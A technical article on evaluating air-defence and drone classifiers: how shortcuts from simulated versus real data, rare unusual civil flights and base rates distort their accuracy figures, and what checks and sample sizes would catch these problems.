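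Kulhandjian and Aslanyan emphasize a second result more. Their program sorted the two types in the middle row into separate groups, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That could help an analyst sort through unknown signatures. In live use, though, the program would first have to detect that the drones were unknown.

The AUC values are also unstable. A second experiment left out the same two drones as the middle row, but the AUC was 55.7 per cent instead of 48.9. A simpler generator's AUC was 45.5 per cent in one experiment and 63.0 in the other, so the ranking of the two methods reversed. All the signals, including those the paper calls real, appear to come from a simulator.

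Other recent papers address related problems. *P-SER* (2026) is about adding new classes to a range-profile classifier, which a defender would want to do after identifying an unknown type. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) applies out-of-distribution detection to the earlier step of detecting a target, and *FARE* (2025) applies it to recognizing faces by radar.

### The same drone in a chamber and outdoors

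An aircraft can also look unfamiliar because the conditions have changed. In *μDopplerTag*, Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues (2026) recorded the same drone in the open and in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They wanted to identify friendly drones by reflective stickers on the rotor blades. Each pattern of stickers on the eight blades forms a code, which a network reads from the micro-Doppler.

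In the chamber, the drone hovered in still air and its rotors turned at the same speed, which produced sharp, steady lines in the spectrum. Outdoors, the lines were wider and noisier but kept their basic arrangement. When the drone accelerated, it tilted and its front and rear rotors turned at different speeds, which split single lines into pairs. When it changed from approaching the radar to moving away, the Doppler shift of its body briefly fell to zero.

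The outdoor conditions were still easy. The drone stayed within 20 m of the radar at a height of 1.5 m, and there was hardly any wind during the more complicated manoeuvres. The stickers also made the blades reflect far more strongly than plain plastic. The team estimates that even an advanced radar typically detects the micro-Doppler of plastic blades only up to about 1 km.

Yerushalimov and colleagues trained one network for the chamber and another for outdoors, so they did not measure how much accuracy a chamber-trained network loses in the field. The chamber network distinguished 43 codes with 99 per cent accuracy when the signal was at least 9 dB above the noise, but with only about 10 per cent accuracy when signal and noise were equally strong. The outdoor network had to distinguish only seven codes, chosen because they were easy to tell apart. To test it, the team cut each recording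 into two-second windows that overlapped by one second and assigned each window at random to the training or test set, so nearly every test window shared half its signal with a training window.

The split lines should be less of a problem for a helicopter, because its main rotor normally turns at an almost constant rate. After an engine failure, however, the pilot descends steeply and lets the airflow drive the rotor, so the rotor speed may vary. Such a descent would look unusual in both motion and micro-Doppler.

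### Measures that an operator can use

Ahmad and colleagues argue that impressive published scores for drone classifiers often come from simulations or from real recordings with strong signals. Signals in service are often weak. The echo from a drone's rotors is roughly 30 to 100 times weaker (15 to 20 dB) than the echo from its body, so it is the first to be lost in noise as the drone flies away.

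They also object to the usual measures. A drone radar may follow 8,000 objects an hour, mostly birds, cars and people, so an error on 0.1 per cent of them causes eight false alarms an hour. Accuracy can stay above 95 per cent while the operators are overwhelmed. Ahmad and colleagues therefore propose measures closer to an operator's concerns, and show them on 25 live trials with one drone in each. The trials lasted about four hours in total and produced over 55,000 tracks. These are the averages for an experimental classifier on data from Thales's Gamekeeper radar:

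| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% |
| Recall: share of a drone's track with the label "drone" | 83% |
| Average confidence in "drone" along a drone's track | 76% |
| Share of drones that receive the label at least once | 98% |
| Delay between the start of a track and the first correct label | 9.15 seconds |
| Other objects that receive the label at least once, per hour | 3.4 |
| The same, per 100 tracks | 0.03 |

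An error on 0.03 per cent of tracks produces 3.4 false alarms an hour, or more than 80 a day. Some customers ask for no more than one every few days or weeks, which Ahmad and colleagues consider unrealistic for a radar alone in a built-up area.

Two of their other proposals would help even more with unusual civil flights. They calculate every measure separately for each recording, so that a bad hour at one site isn't lost in an average. They also suggest listing the harmless tracks, perhaps ten per recording, that the classifier scored as most likely to be drones. An engineer could look into each one and might find an autogyro or a crop-spraying aircraft that an average would not have revealed.

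The measures apply to larger aircraft without much change, but the results don't, because the trials had reliable position data only for the drones and nobody knows what most of the other objects were. The 3.4 alarms an hour may or may not include light aircraft, so the false threat rate for civil aircraft is unknown.

### Drones that anyone can buy

The case against these classifiers is weaker for commercial drones, because they are easy to buy. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Drone Model Classification* used nine drone models on various flight paths and reached accuracies of up to 98 per cent. The live trials that Ahmad and colleagues describe also used real drones, over half of them flying more than 3 km away.

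Civil aircraft are just as accessible. A team worried about autogyros could hire one for an afternoon and record it from several sides, in a steep descent as well as in level flight. The harm from a mistaken engagement would far outweigh the rental fee. But this works only for types that somebody has thought of and that can be hired, which rules out bombers and foreign attack helicopters.

Simulation may also work better for micro-Doppler than its record elsewhere suggests. Ahmad and colleagues show the output of a small network, trained only on synthetic data, as it followed a DJI Inspire 2. Its confidence varied, but it recognized the drone reasonably well. One drone is limited evidence, but the test did use a real radar.

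*DNN Transfer Learning from Diversified Micro-Doppler for Motion Classification* (Seyfioglu, Erol and colleagues, 2018) cites further evidence from a 2015 experiment that computed radar signatures from recordings of human movement. A classifier trained on these signatures came within 1 per cent of one trained on real radar data.

Seyfioglu and colleagues recorded five people with a depth camera, then varied the height, speed and gait in those recordings to produce 32,000 simulated radar signatures of seven activities, such as walking, limping and falling. They trained a network on these signatures and then adjusted it with 474 real radar recordings. It correctly classified 97 per cent of another 120 real recordings, compared with 86 per cent for a network trained only on the real data.

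Two networks that were pretrained on ordinary photographs and then trained on the same 474 recordings reached 94 and 95 per cent, so most of that gain did not depend on the simulation. The simulated signatures added about two to four correct answers out of 120. The real training and test recordings also came from the same laboratory and probably from the same people.

Aircraft should be easier to simulate than walking people in one respect, because a rotor is stiff and repeats the same motion, while a person has many joints and an individual gait. An engineer can also estimate the number and length of a rotor's blades from photographs. But the simulated people were based on recordings of real movement, whereas an engineer has to guess how fast a foreign helicopter's rotor turns under load and how its blades reflect radar.

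The simulated signatures also helped the network classify activities that nobody had simulated. Seyfioglu and colleagues added crawling, creeping, wheelchair use and walking on crutches to the real data. The network pretrained on simulations of the original seven activities classified all eleven with 95.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 87 per cent without simulation. A team with simulations of common helicopters might likewise need fewer recordings of an autogyro, but it would still need some, because the network learned the four new activities from real examples of each.

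## When each class comes from its own source, and what mixing sources repairs

Seyfioglu and colleagues had real radar recordings of every activity their network had to recognize, and simulation only added to them. An air-defence team usually has real tracks of civil flights but must simulate the threats. If the simulator leaves artifacts in its tracks, a classifier can score well by learning those artifacts instead of the way a missile flies. This problem, source confounding, arises when each class comes from a different data source. Benchmarks that contain measured data for airliners and computed data for warplanes avoid it only because researchers score the two sets separately.

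### A small difference in noise

Suppose the speeds in real civil tracks scatter by 1.0 m/s around a smooth curve, while those in simulated threat tracks scatter by 0.8 m/s because an engineer added slightly too little noise. Nobody would notice this on a plot. But a classifier can estimate the scatter of each track and answer "civil" whenever it exceeds 0.89 m/s. An estimate from n independent readings typically misses the true scatter by a fraction 1/√(2n), so each class lies

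z = √(2n) × (1.0 − 0.8) / (1.0 + 0.8)

standard errors from the threshold. A bell curve then gives the accuracy:

| Readings per track | z | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 200 | 2.2 | 98.7% |
| 500 | 3.5 | 99.98% |

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* uses 50 readings a second, so ten seconds of flight supply 500 readings. The held-out tracks come from the same two sources and have the same difference in scatter, so a rule can score well on the test without using speed, altitude or turns.

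In service, every track comes from a real sensor. This rule labels every missile "civil" if a defender's radar produces a scatter of 1.2 m/s, and every airliner a threat if another system smooths its tracks until the scatter falls to 0.6 m/s. Testing on unusual civil flights from the same logs wouldn't expose the fault, because an emergency descent recorded by ADS-B has the same scatter as other ADS-B tracks, and the rule labels it correctly based on that scatter rather than on how the aircraft flew.

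A source can leave traces in the data other than noise. A simulator produces readings at regular intervals, while ADS-B reports arrive irregularly and some go missing. ADS-B also carries no radar cross-section (RCS). If a team fills the empty column with an average value, every civil track has a constant RCS, while the RCS of every simulated threat varies.

Cleaning the data can also add traces. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) uses real flights from OpenSky and fills short gaps in altitude with straight lines. Along these lines the climb rate is constant and the vertical acceleration is zero, which a flight simulator seldom produces in a climb. Resampling all tracks to the same rate would not remove this pattern. The same cleaning step discards flights with excessively high climb or descent rates. This helps remove faulty reports but may also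 remove emergency descents.

### Why a classifier prefers the trace

Most classifiers also use motion, so they should fail less completely than the invented rule. How much they rely on the source depends partly on how hard the real task is. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models tend to rely on an irrelevant feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones. When an airliner and a fighter cruise alike, a classifier can separate them more easily by the noise in their tracks than by their motion.

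The survey also describes programs that look for such shortcuts automatically. Many of them need some examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a fully confounded air-track dataset has none, because all its threat tracks are simulated and all its civil tracks are real.

Classifiers of ground vehicles in radar images can get much of their accuracy from something other than the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image of a widely used set of ten military types, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. In a newer set of 40 civilian types, the figure was 63.3 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in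 SAR ATR* (2023) likewise found that, in the older set, the ground around a vehicle is correlated between training and test images.

Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes from the newer set and tested them on three different, cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent on whole images but 30.8 per cent on the vehicle alone, so the background had become misleading. Another network, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied even more on the background, although its ordinary test score was almost the same.

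### Tumours from one dataset, healthy tissue from another

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) deliberately created source confounding by taking all their tumour images from a Duke University collection and all their healthy images from fastMRI, a collection made for research on image reconstruction. They trained two networks on these images, each a single slice of a breast scan, and tested them on MAMA-MIA, an independent collection from several hospitals that supplied both healthy and tumour slices.

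The remedy, class-wise mixing, puts slices from both sources into both classes. The tumour class contained all the Duke tumour slices plus fastMRI tumour slices, up to 40 per cent of the Duke number. The healthy class was built the same way, with the sources reversed. The networks and training procedure stayed the same.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy on MAMA-MIA | Tumour slices found | Healthy slices called tumours |
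|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | WaveViT-Small | 50.48% | 99.86% | 99% |
| Confounded | EfficientNet-B3 | 52.65% | 99.46% | 94% |
| Mixed | WaveViT-Small | 84.63% | 96.46% | 27% |
| Mixed | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.84% | 99.73% | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. It corresponds to the false threat rate in air defence, and it shows that the confounded networks found more than 99 per cent of tumours by calling nearly everything a tumour. Dadrast and Usefi give scores only for the independent collection, so we can't tell how accurate the networks were on held-out data from the two original sources.

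The mixing was far from complete because fastMRI had too few tumour slices to reach the 40 per cent target. It supplied only 3,672, compared with 19,071 from Duke. Labelling every Duke slice a tumour and every fastMRI slice healthy would still be right for 80 per cent of the mixed training set, compared with 73 per cent for labelling every slice a tumour. Mixing therefore seems to help even when the source still predicts the class fairly well, probably because the network now has examples that it can classify correctly only from the tissue.

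Some of the gain may have come instead because the new training set resembled the test more closely: the healthy slices added from Duke came from patients with cancer, as did those in MAMA-MIA. Training a network on Duke's tumour and healthy slices alone would have shown how much the second source contributed.

### Why the error may point the other way in air defence

The confounded networks probably labelled so many scans "tumour" because the new scans looked more like Duke's than like fastMRI's. If a classifier is trained on real civil tracks and simulated threats, real sensor noise appears only in the civil class. Every track in service is real, so the classifier may label a real missile "civil". The civil flights most likely to be mislabelled are those whose tracks look unlike the real training data, perhaps because a different radar recorded them or software smoothed them heavily.

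Track classifiers may not fail to the same degree as the breast-scan networks. A network can find traces of the scanner in a scan's thousands of pixels, while many track classifiers use a few dozen averages and extremes. Averaging hides some traces of the data's source, but many classifiers also use a track's scatter as a feature, which may still reveal the source.

The remedy applies only in part here, because mixing sources within each class would need real threat tracks. A team can easily add simulated civil flights, but every real track in the training set is still civil, and a classifier can learn that. Suppose the set has 1,000 real civil tracks, 1,000 simulated civil tracks and 1,000 simulated threats, and motion alone can classify 90 per cent of each group correctly. A classifier that labels every real track "civil" and uses motion only for simulated ones gets 2,800 of the 3,000 right,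 or 93.3 per cent. It scores more than 3 points higher than a classifier that uses motion for every track, but it misses every real threat.

Adding simulated civil flights to the training data helps protect the people aboard an unusual civil flight. The classifier can no longer treat every track that looks simulated as a threat, so it has to use motion to separate simulated civil flights from simulated threats.

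### Adding positives from elsewhere

A defender who has a few real threat tracks might add many simulated ones to them. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested a similar step on breast X-rays in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. Their main collection came from a Canadian screening programme, and only 149 of its 5,997 cases were suspicious. They added abnormal cases from a Chinese digital collection (CMMD), from an American collection of scanned films (CBIS-DDSM), or from both. All the normal cases and the whole test set still came from the screening programme.

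| Added to the training set | AUC | Suspicious images found | Normal images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| CMMD cases | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| Both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

Adding positive examples lowered the AUC and made the classifier miss more positives. In air defence, this would mean that the classifier labels more real threats "civil" after a team adds simulated threats to the training set.

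The team then used a classifier to predict, from the same image features, which collection each image came from. It was correct for 98.8 to 100 per cent of the images from each collection, although every image had gone through identical preprocessing. The collections' different shares of abnormal cases can't explain this result, because the same features were much worse at separating suspicious from normal images.

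Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that source signatures drew the classifier away from the signs of disease. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this effect from a possible effect of their training procedure. Each batch of 80 images contained exactly 20 positives, and the screening programme had only about a hundred suspicious cases for training, while each outside collection had well over a thousand. Most of the 20 would therefore have been outside images, which often show obvious cancers, and the classifier would have trained much less on subtle cases like those in the test.

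Such signatures are common in simulated data too. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could tell real people's behaviour from the output of various simulators with 91 to 99.6 per cent accuracy.

### A few real images among many simulated ones

Mixing worked much better in a TNO experiment on photographs of military vehicles. Heslinga and colleagues placed 3D models of 15 vehicle types in 100 photographed landscapes and generated 800 images per type, varying the distance, angle, paint and equipment. They then tested a detector on 449 real photographs and measured its mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both identifying the vehicle and locating it in the picture.

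| Training data for each vehicle type | mAP on real photographs |
|---|---|
| 800 simulated images | 0.338 |
| 800 simulated and 2 real images | 0.559 |
| 800 simulated and 24 real images | 0.762 |

A total of thirty real photographs raised the score by nearly two thirds. Every vehicle type had the same number of real and simulated images, so an image's source gave no clue to its type. An air-defence team with real tracks for only the civil classes can't copy this design, and the TNO result is not evidence that adding a few real airliner tracks would improve a set of simulated missile tracks.

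After training, the team plotted the detector's internal features. Real and simulated images still formed clearly separate groups, even though the detector scored 0.762. A network can evidently encode the source of an image without using it to produce the answer. The near-perfect source prediction in the X-ray study is therefore a reason to suspect that the classifier used the source, but not proof.

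Heslinga and colleagues also tested how variety in the simulated images affected performance, using four vehicle types. Reducing any one kind of variation, such as the number of landscapes or viewing angles, lowered the score on real photographs. With all 15 vehicle types, the more varied set still did better after the team added real images.

An air-defence classifier could mistake unusual civil flights for threats if only the threat class has varied training data. If simulated threats cover every speed, turn and viewing angle while real airliners fly routine routes, almost any odd track resembles a threat more than it resembles an airliner in the training data. Shaya found a related effect in radar images of vehicles. When every type had a 45-degree gap between its training images and the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When most types had training images at the test angle, accuracy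 for the others fell to 9.0 per cent, and the classifier mistook most of their images for a type with training images at that angle. A classifier could mislabel range profiles of banking airliners in the same way.

### Simulated targets in real recordings

TNO's second experiment used sonar to look for unexploded bombs on and under the seabed. Sonar recordings are plentiful but contain hardly any threats, so the team simulated more than 1,000 echoes from two aluminium dummies and inserted them into recordings of the real seabed. The simulations varied the angle, burial depth and sediment type. For the harmless class, the team used some 400 to 500 real echoes from clutter. They tested on 87 real echoes from the dummies and 153 from clutter.

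Insertion gives both classes the same background, so a classifier can't recognize the simulated bombs by an artificially clean seabed. The bomb's own echo is still simulated, and a classifier could learn that difference instead. The test used the real dummies to check for this, since a classifier that had learned to identify bombs by their simulated echoes would have missed them.

The result depended on the form of the input. When the classifier used sonar images, it did only slightly worse on real dummies than on simulated ones. When it used charts of echo strength by frequency and angle, it did much worse on the real ones. Heslinga and colleagues published these results as curves, without summary numbers. They note that the images had a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The charts may therefore have failed because they were noisier, because the simulated resonances were wrong, or both.

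In a third experiment, the team inserted simulated steel and granite spheres into simulated seas. Classifiers did worst when their training data came only from other sea conditions, and improved after training on spheres inserted into the test conditions. A radar team could likewise insert its simulated threats into recordings from each site where the classifier will operate. But all the data in this experiment were simulated, so it can't show how well the method would work with real echoes.

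### A control that exists in both forms

Particle physicists face the same imbalance when they search for a decay that nobody has seen, because they can record the background but have to simulate the signal. In 2015, the LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, held a public competition to find a tau particle decaying into three muons. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) how the organisers tested whether a classifier relied on the difference between simulated and real data.

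They chose a known decay with a similar shape, for which they had both recordings and simulations, and ran each classifier on both. If the classifier ignored the source, the two sets of scores should have had nearly the same distribution. The organisers measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

KS = max |F_simulated − F_real|,

where F is the share of events that score below a given value, and the maximum runs over all values. They required a distance below 0.09. For aircraft, the known decay could be an airliner flight, recorded by a radar and then repeated in the simulator. If 90 per cent of the real flights had a threat score below 0.2 but only 70 per cent of the simulated copies did, the distance would be at least 0.20, and the classifier would fail.

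Baalouch, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics*, trained two networks on the competition's data. The first, an ordinary network, was 88.1 per cent accurate but had a distance of 0.19. The second had an extra output trained to predict the source of the control events, while the shared part of the network was trained to make that prediction fail. It was 84.0 per cent accurate, with a distance of 0.06. Part of the ordinary network's 4-point lead may have come from recognizing the source, and losing that part would not matter.

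This method could weaken the classifier's learned rule that real tracks are civil, without needing real threat tracks. It assumes that the simulator makes the same errors for the control as for the signal. That is reasonable for two particle decays in one detector, and fairly reasonable for radar noise on an airliner and a missile. It is much less safe for the missile's shape or tactics, because airliner data contain no information about them.

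Vicens Gaitan, one of the competition's prize winners, used a simpler remedy. He added a few simulated control events to the training data and labelled them as background, so a simulated event was no longer certain to be a signal. Adding simulated airliners to the civil class is the same one-sided mixing. Other competitors got a perfect score by getting round the organisers' checks, so passing such a test isn't strong evidence if a team tuned its classifier until it passed.

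Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a real-time FPGA-based CNN trigger operating on full-granularity calorimeter images*, added recorded detector noise to simulated decays and trained a network to separate these from recorded background. They also compared recorded and simulated events from a control decay. At the same threshold, 93.71 per cent of the recorded events and 92.17 per cent of the simulated ones passed, a difference of only 1.54 points. The control decay produced only photons, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the simulation reproduces other particles.

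### Checks for an air-track dataset

The simplest check is to train a model to predict a track's source from its features. If all civil tracks are real and all threat tracks are simulated, this is the same task as recognizing threats, so the result can't distinguish a good classifier from a confounded one. The team therefore also needs simulated airliners, and should train the source predictor only on real and simulated airliners. An accuracy near 50 per cent means that this predictor found no difference between the sources, though a stronger one might. A high accuracy shows that there is a difference, and examining the features behind it may reveal a simulation mistake, such as airliners that fly too slowly. The check can't find a similar mistake in the simulated bombers, because there are no real ones to compare them with.

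A variation on Shaya's experiment can show whether the trace also separates the classes. The team would subtract a smooth curve from each track and train a classifier on the leftover scatter and the times of the readings. If the classifier could still separate civil flights from threats, the dataset would probably be confounded. However, the scatter also contains some real evidence, because a smooth curve fits a hard turn badly and leaves larger errors.

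The team can simulate civil flights with the same tool that generates the threats, and use them both to test the classifier and to improve its training set. Before adding the simulated flights to the training set, the team can run the existing classifier on them. If it labels them as threats but labels the matching real flights "civil", it is probably responding to the data's source rather than the aircraft's motion. The simulated civil flights should include emergency descents, survey lines and aerobatics, so that the threat class isn't the only one with unusual motion. Passing this test doesn't show how the classifier would treat a real missile, and if the simulation envelope for civil flights is wrong, the added examples will teach the classifier the wrong limits.

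The third check is to pass real civil tracks and simulated threats through one sensor model. The program treats each track as the aircraft's true path, computes what a radar would measure, adds noise and missed detections, and runs the same tracking filter on all the results. The team can then repeat the source prediction to see whether the tracks still carry traces of their source. *Stone Soup* (2025) uses a simple sensor model of this kind, with a radar that measures the distance and bearing of ten simulated aircraft.

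Some difference between the sources may remain, because the real tracks already contained errors. If an ADS-B track has a scatter of 0.3 m/s and the radar model adds 1.0 m/s, the total is √(0.3² + 1.0²), or 1.04 m/s. A simulated threat has only the 1.0 m/s from the model. By the earlier formula, 1,000 independent readings would distinguish the two with 83 per cent accuracy. The team could smooth the civil tracks first, but that would also blur the start of an emergency descent or the turns in a survey pattern.

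Using one sensor model for both classes also doesn't fix the model's omissions. If the model leaves out the inflated speeds that NASA found at the start of real radar tracks, both classes will lack them in training but have them in service. The defender could reproduce such errors in the threat tracks by inserting simulated echoes into raw recordings from its own radar, before detection and tracking. Civil tracks from the same radar would already contain them. The defender could also record friendly fighters on that radar, which would give the threat class some real noise and weaken the link between real data and the civil class. But these recordings would show only how friendly crews fly.

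## How many unusual flights a test needs

After checking its data for traces of the source, a team still needs to know how its classifier treats unusual civil flights. A random sample of public tracking data is cheap and contains only real flights, but unusual flights are so rare in it that a classifier could fail on many of them with almost no effect on its score.

### A score averaged over groups

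Accuracy is a weighted average. For a test set made up of several groups of flights,

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …,

where wᵢ is the share of the test set that belongs to group i and aᵢ is the accuracy on that group. Error rates combine in the same way.

Suppose a test set has 100,000 civil flights, of which 100 are unusual. The classifier puts 0.5 per cent of the ordinary flights and 40 per cent of the unusual ones in a threat class.

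| Group | Flights | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 0.5% | about 500 |
| Unusual | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.54% | about 540 |

The team would report an accuracy of 99.46 per cent. If the classifier had handled unusual flights as well as ordinary ones, the figure would have been 99.50 per cent, and if it had called every unusual flight a threat, 99.40 per cent. Nobody could tell these three classifiers apart by their scores. The number of errors on ordinary flights typically varies by about 22 from one random sample to the next, so even 40 extra errors could be due to chance. A random test set of 1,000 flights would be even worse, because the chance that it contained no unusual flights would be more than one in three.

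The same averaging occurs in published results, even when the groups are less unequal. In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Classifying ADS-B Trajectory Shapes Using a Dense Feed-Forward Neural Network*, Gingrass (2020) trained a network to sort tracks into nine shapes. It classified 71 per cent of 2,184 test tracks correctly. But 1,495 of the tracks were straight, and the network recognized 95 per cent of those and only 21 per cent of the other 689. A program that labelled every track straight would have scored 68 per cent. Gingrass warns that the accuracy may mislead for this reason, and gives precision and recall for every shape.

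### Ten flights or three hundred

Testing a classifier on ten unusual flights would almost certainly reveal a failure rate of 40 per cent. The chance that such a classifier correctly classifies all of n independent unusual flights is 0.6ⁿ, which is 8 per cent for five flights and 0.6 per cent for ten.

Showing that the error rate is low takes many more. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

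(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is about −p. The last column of this table assumes that one civil flight in 1,000 is unusual, as in the example.

| Unusual flights, all classified correctly | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Random civil flights needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
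| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

To claim that a classifier mislabels fewer than 1 per cent of unusual flights, a team must therefore test it on about 300 of them without an error. The team needs about 470 flights if the classifier makes one error, and about 630 if it makes two. By this standard, NASA's perfect score on the first second of 21 Cessna tracks shows only that the error rate is below 13 per cent, even if the tracks were independent.

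The limit also applies only to the mixture of flights in the test. If 290 of the 300 flights are survey patterns and ten are emergency descents, a classifier could mislabel every descent and still have an error rate of 3.3 per cent. A team that wants a 1 per cent limit for each of six kinds of unusual flight needs about 1,800 flights, all classified correctly.

### Thirty flights by the same aircraft

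The 3/n rule assumes that each flight is an independent chance for the classifier to fail. Repeated flights by one aircraft don't meet this condition. A survey company may fly the same Cessna at the same speed along similar lines for weeks, so a classifier that gets one of those flights right will probably get the others right too.

Statisticians have an approximate correction for this. If a test has n flights, with m from each aircraft, they are worth about

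n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent flights, where ρ is the correlation between the results for two flights by one aircraft. With 300 flights from ten aircraft, m is 30. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 flights are worth only about 19, and the upper limit after a perfect score rises from 1 per cent to about 15. If ρ is 1, they are worth ten flights, one per aircraft.

A team can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because without any errors it can't tell whether errors cluster by aircraft. The cautious choice is to count aircraft instead of flights. Even that count may overstate the number of independent examples if one operator trained all the pilots or one customer ordered all the surveys.

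*Using Autoencoders To Learn Interesting Features For Detecting Surveillance Aircraft* is an extreme case. Its data set has 9,017 one-hour sequences from only 41 aircraft over nine days. That is about 220 sequences per aircraft, but nine days have only 216 hours, so some sequences from the same aircraft must overlap even if it never landed. The study set aside 20 per cent of the sequences for validation. If the split was random, nearly all of those sequences came from aircraft that were also in the training set, at the same places and perhaps in the same hour. For estimating the error rate on unfamiliar surveillance aircraft, the sample size is at most 41.

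### How many alarms are real

Suppose an operator's radar follows 10,000 civil tracks for every threat, and the classifier detects 95 per cent of threats. With the false threat rate of 0.54 per cent from the example, the 10,000 civil tracks produce 54 alarms and the threat produces 0.95 on average. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 54) = 1.7 per cent.

Among 10,000 civil tracks, ten are unusual flights, and these produce about four of the 54 false alarms. Unusual flights are therefore 0.1 per cent of civil traffic but 7 per cent of the false alarms. If engineers then reduce the error rate on ordinary flights tenfold, to 0.05 per cent, ordinary flights produce five false alarms and unusual ones still produce four. The operator has nine false alarms to check instead of 54, which is a large improvement. But nearly half of them are unusual flights, and the operator may have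 become more willing to believe an alarm.

Improving the classifier on ordinary traffic alone also has limited benefit. Even if it never mislabelled an ordinary flight, there would still be four false alarms for every 0.95 real ones, so only 19 per cent of alarms would be real.

### Scores from balanced training sets

Many classifiers report a score between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability of a threat. Whether the score is actually that probability depends on the share of threats in the training set. Engineers often train on equal numbers of civil and threat tracks so that a model can't do well by labeling every track civil.

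Suppose a pattern of motion appears in 99 per cent of threat tracks and 1 per cent of civil tracks. In a training set with 1,000 of each, 990 threats and ten civil flights show it, so a well-fitted model gives such a track a score of 0.99. But among 10,000 civil tracks and one threat, about 100 civil tracks and the one threat show it, so the real probability that such a track is a threat is about 1 per cent.

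The correction uses odds, which are the probability of a threat divided by the probability of a civil flight. For a score s,

true odds = s/(1 − s) × (threats per civil track in use) / (threats per civil track in training).

With equal numbers in training, the last term is 1. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, and multiplying by 1/10,000 gives odds of 0.0099, a probability of just under 1 per cent. The simulated set from IIT Madras was skewed further, because five of its eight equally large classes were military aircraft, missiles or small drones.

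The calculation is simple, but it needs the proportion of threats among the tracks the classifier sees in use. In peacetime a defender can count civil tracks and knows that threats are close to zero. In a conflict yesterday's count is a poor guide to the next hour. The proportion may change within minutes, because an enemy chooses when to attack and may send many missiles at once, while airlines leave the area or an authority closes the airspace. This table shows what the same three scores mean for different proportions, again with equal numbers in training.

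| Score | One threat per 10,000 civil tracks | One per 100 | One per 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 91% | 99% |

If a crew expects a raid and assumes the proportion of threats in the last column while airliners are still flying, a score of 0.99 looks nearly conclusive when it should count for very little. A display could avoid choosing a column by showing the odds before correction, which are how much more typical the track is of threats than of civil flights. The crew would then have to judge the proportion of threats themselves, under pressure, but the display wouldn't present a guess at that proportion as a measurement.

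The correction also can't make up for missing training data. It multiplies every track's odds by the same number, so their order doesn't change. If the training set contained no civil emergency descents, an airliner making one may score 0.99 for that reason alone. In peacetime or war, its corrected probability will be the same as that of a real threat with the same score.

A conflict probably changes the mixture of civil flights as well. When scheduled airlines stay away, a larger share of what remains may be evacuation flights, medical helicopters and airliners turning back. If unusual flights rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent of civil traffic, the classifier in the example would have a false threat rate of

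0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.45 per cent,

about eight times the rate in the test, with no change in the classifier or in its accuracy on either group. Gingrass makes the general point that an accuracy figure assumes known class proportions in the place of use. The same is true of the groups within a class.

### Flights that declared an emergency

A team that wants hundreds of unusual flights can have a program search years of logs for the transponder codes that crews use to report an emergency. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, lists three in its indicator *1.306 Emergencies by Squawk Code*: 7500 for a hijacking, 7600 for a radio failure and 7700 for any other emergency.

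*Reference datasets for in-flight emergency situations* (2020) is a public collection of OpenSky flights that sent the emergency code 7700 between January 2018 and January 2020. The researchers added what they could find about each emergency from Twitter and The Aviation Herald, a website that reports incidents. They recorded the intended destination, the airport where the aircraft landed and whether it dumped fuel. They found no explanation for some flights and warn that some entries may be wrong.

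The collection contains few of the emergency descents that a tester would want. *Analysing in-flight emergencies using big data*, a worked example for the open-source library traffic, finds 31 flights in 25 months with a cabin-pressure problem or a cracked windshield, 27 of which diverted. Such flights usually descend rapidly to about 10,000 feet. If a classifier got all 31 right, the upper limit on its error rate would still be 9 per cent. At that rate of collection, gathering 300 flights would take about 20 years.

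Searching a larger network would find more unusual flights. Flightradar24's *Are flights squawking 7700 more often* counted an average of 36 events a week between late December 2022 and mid-March 2024, with a range of 19 to 67. That is nearly 1,900 a year, though an event may be a sick passenger on an otherwise normal flight. Other emergencies produce different tracks, such as circling to burn fuel or several attempts to land, and each kind needs its own count.

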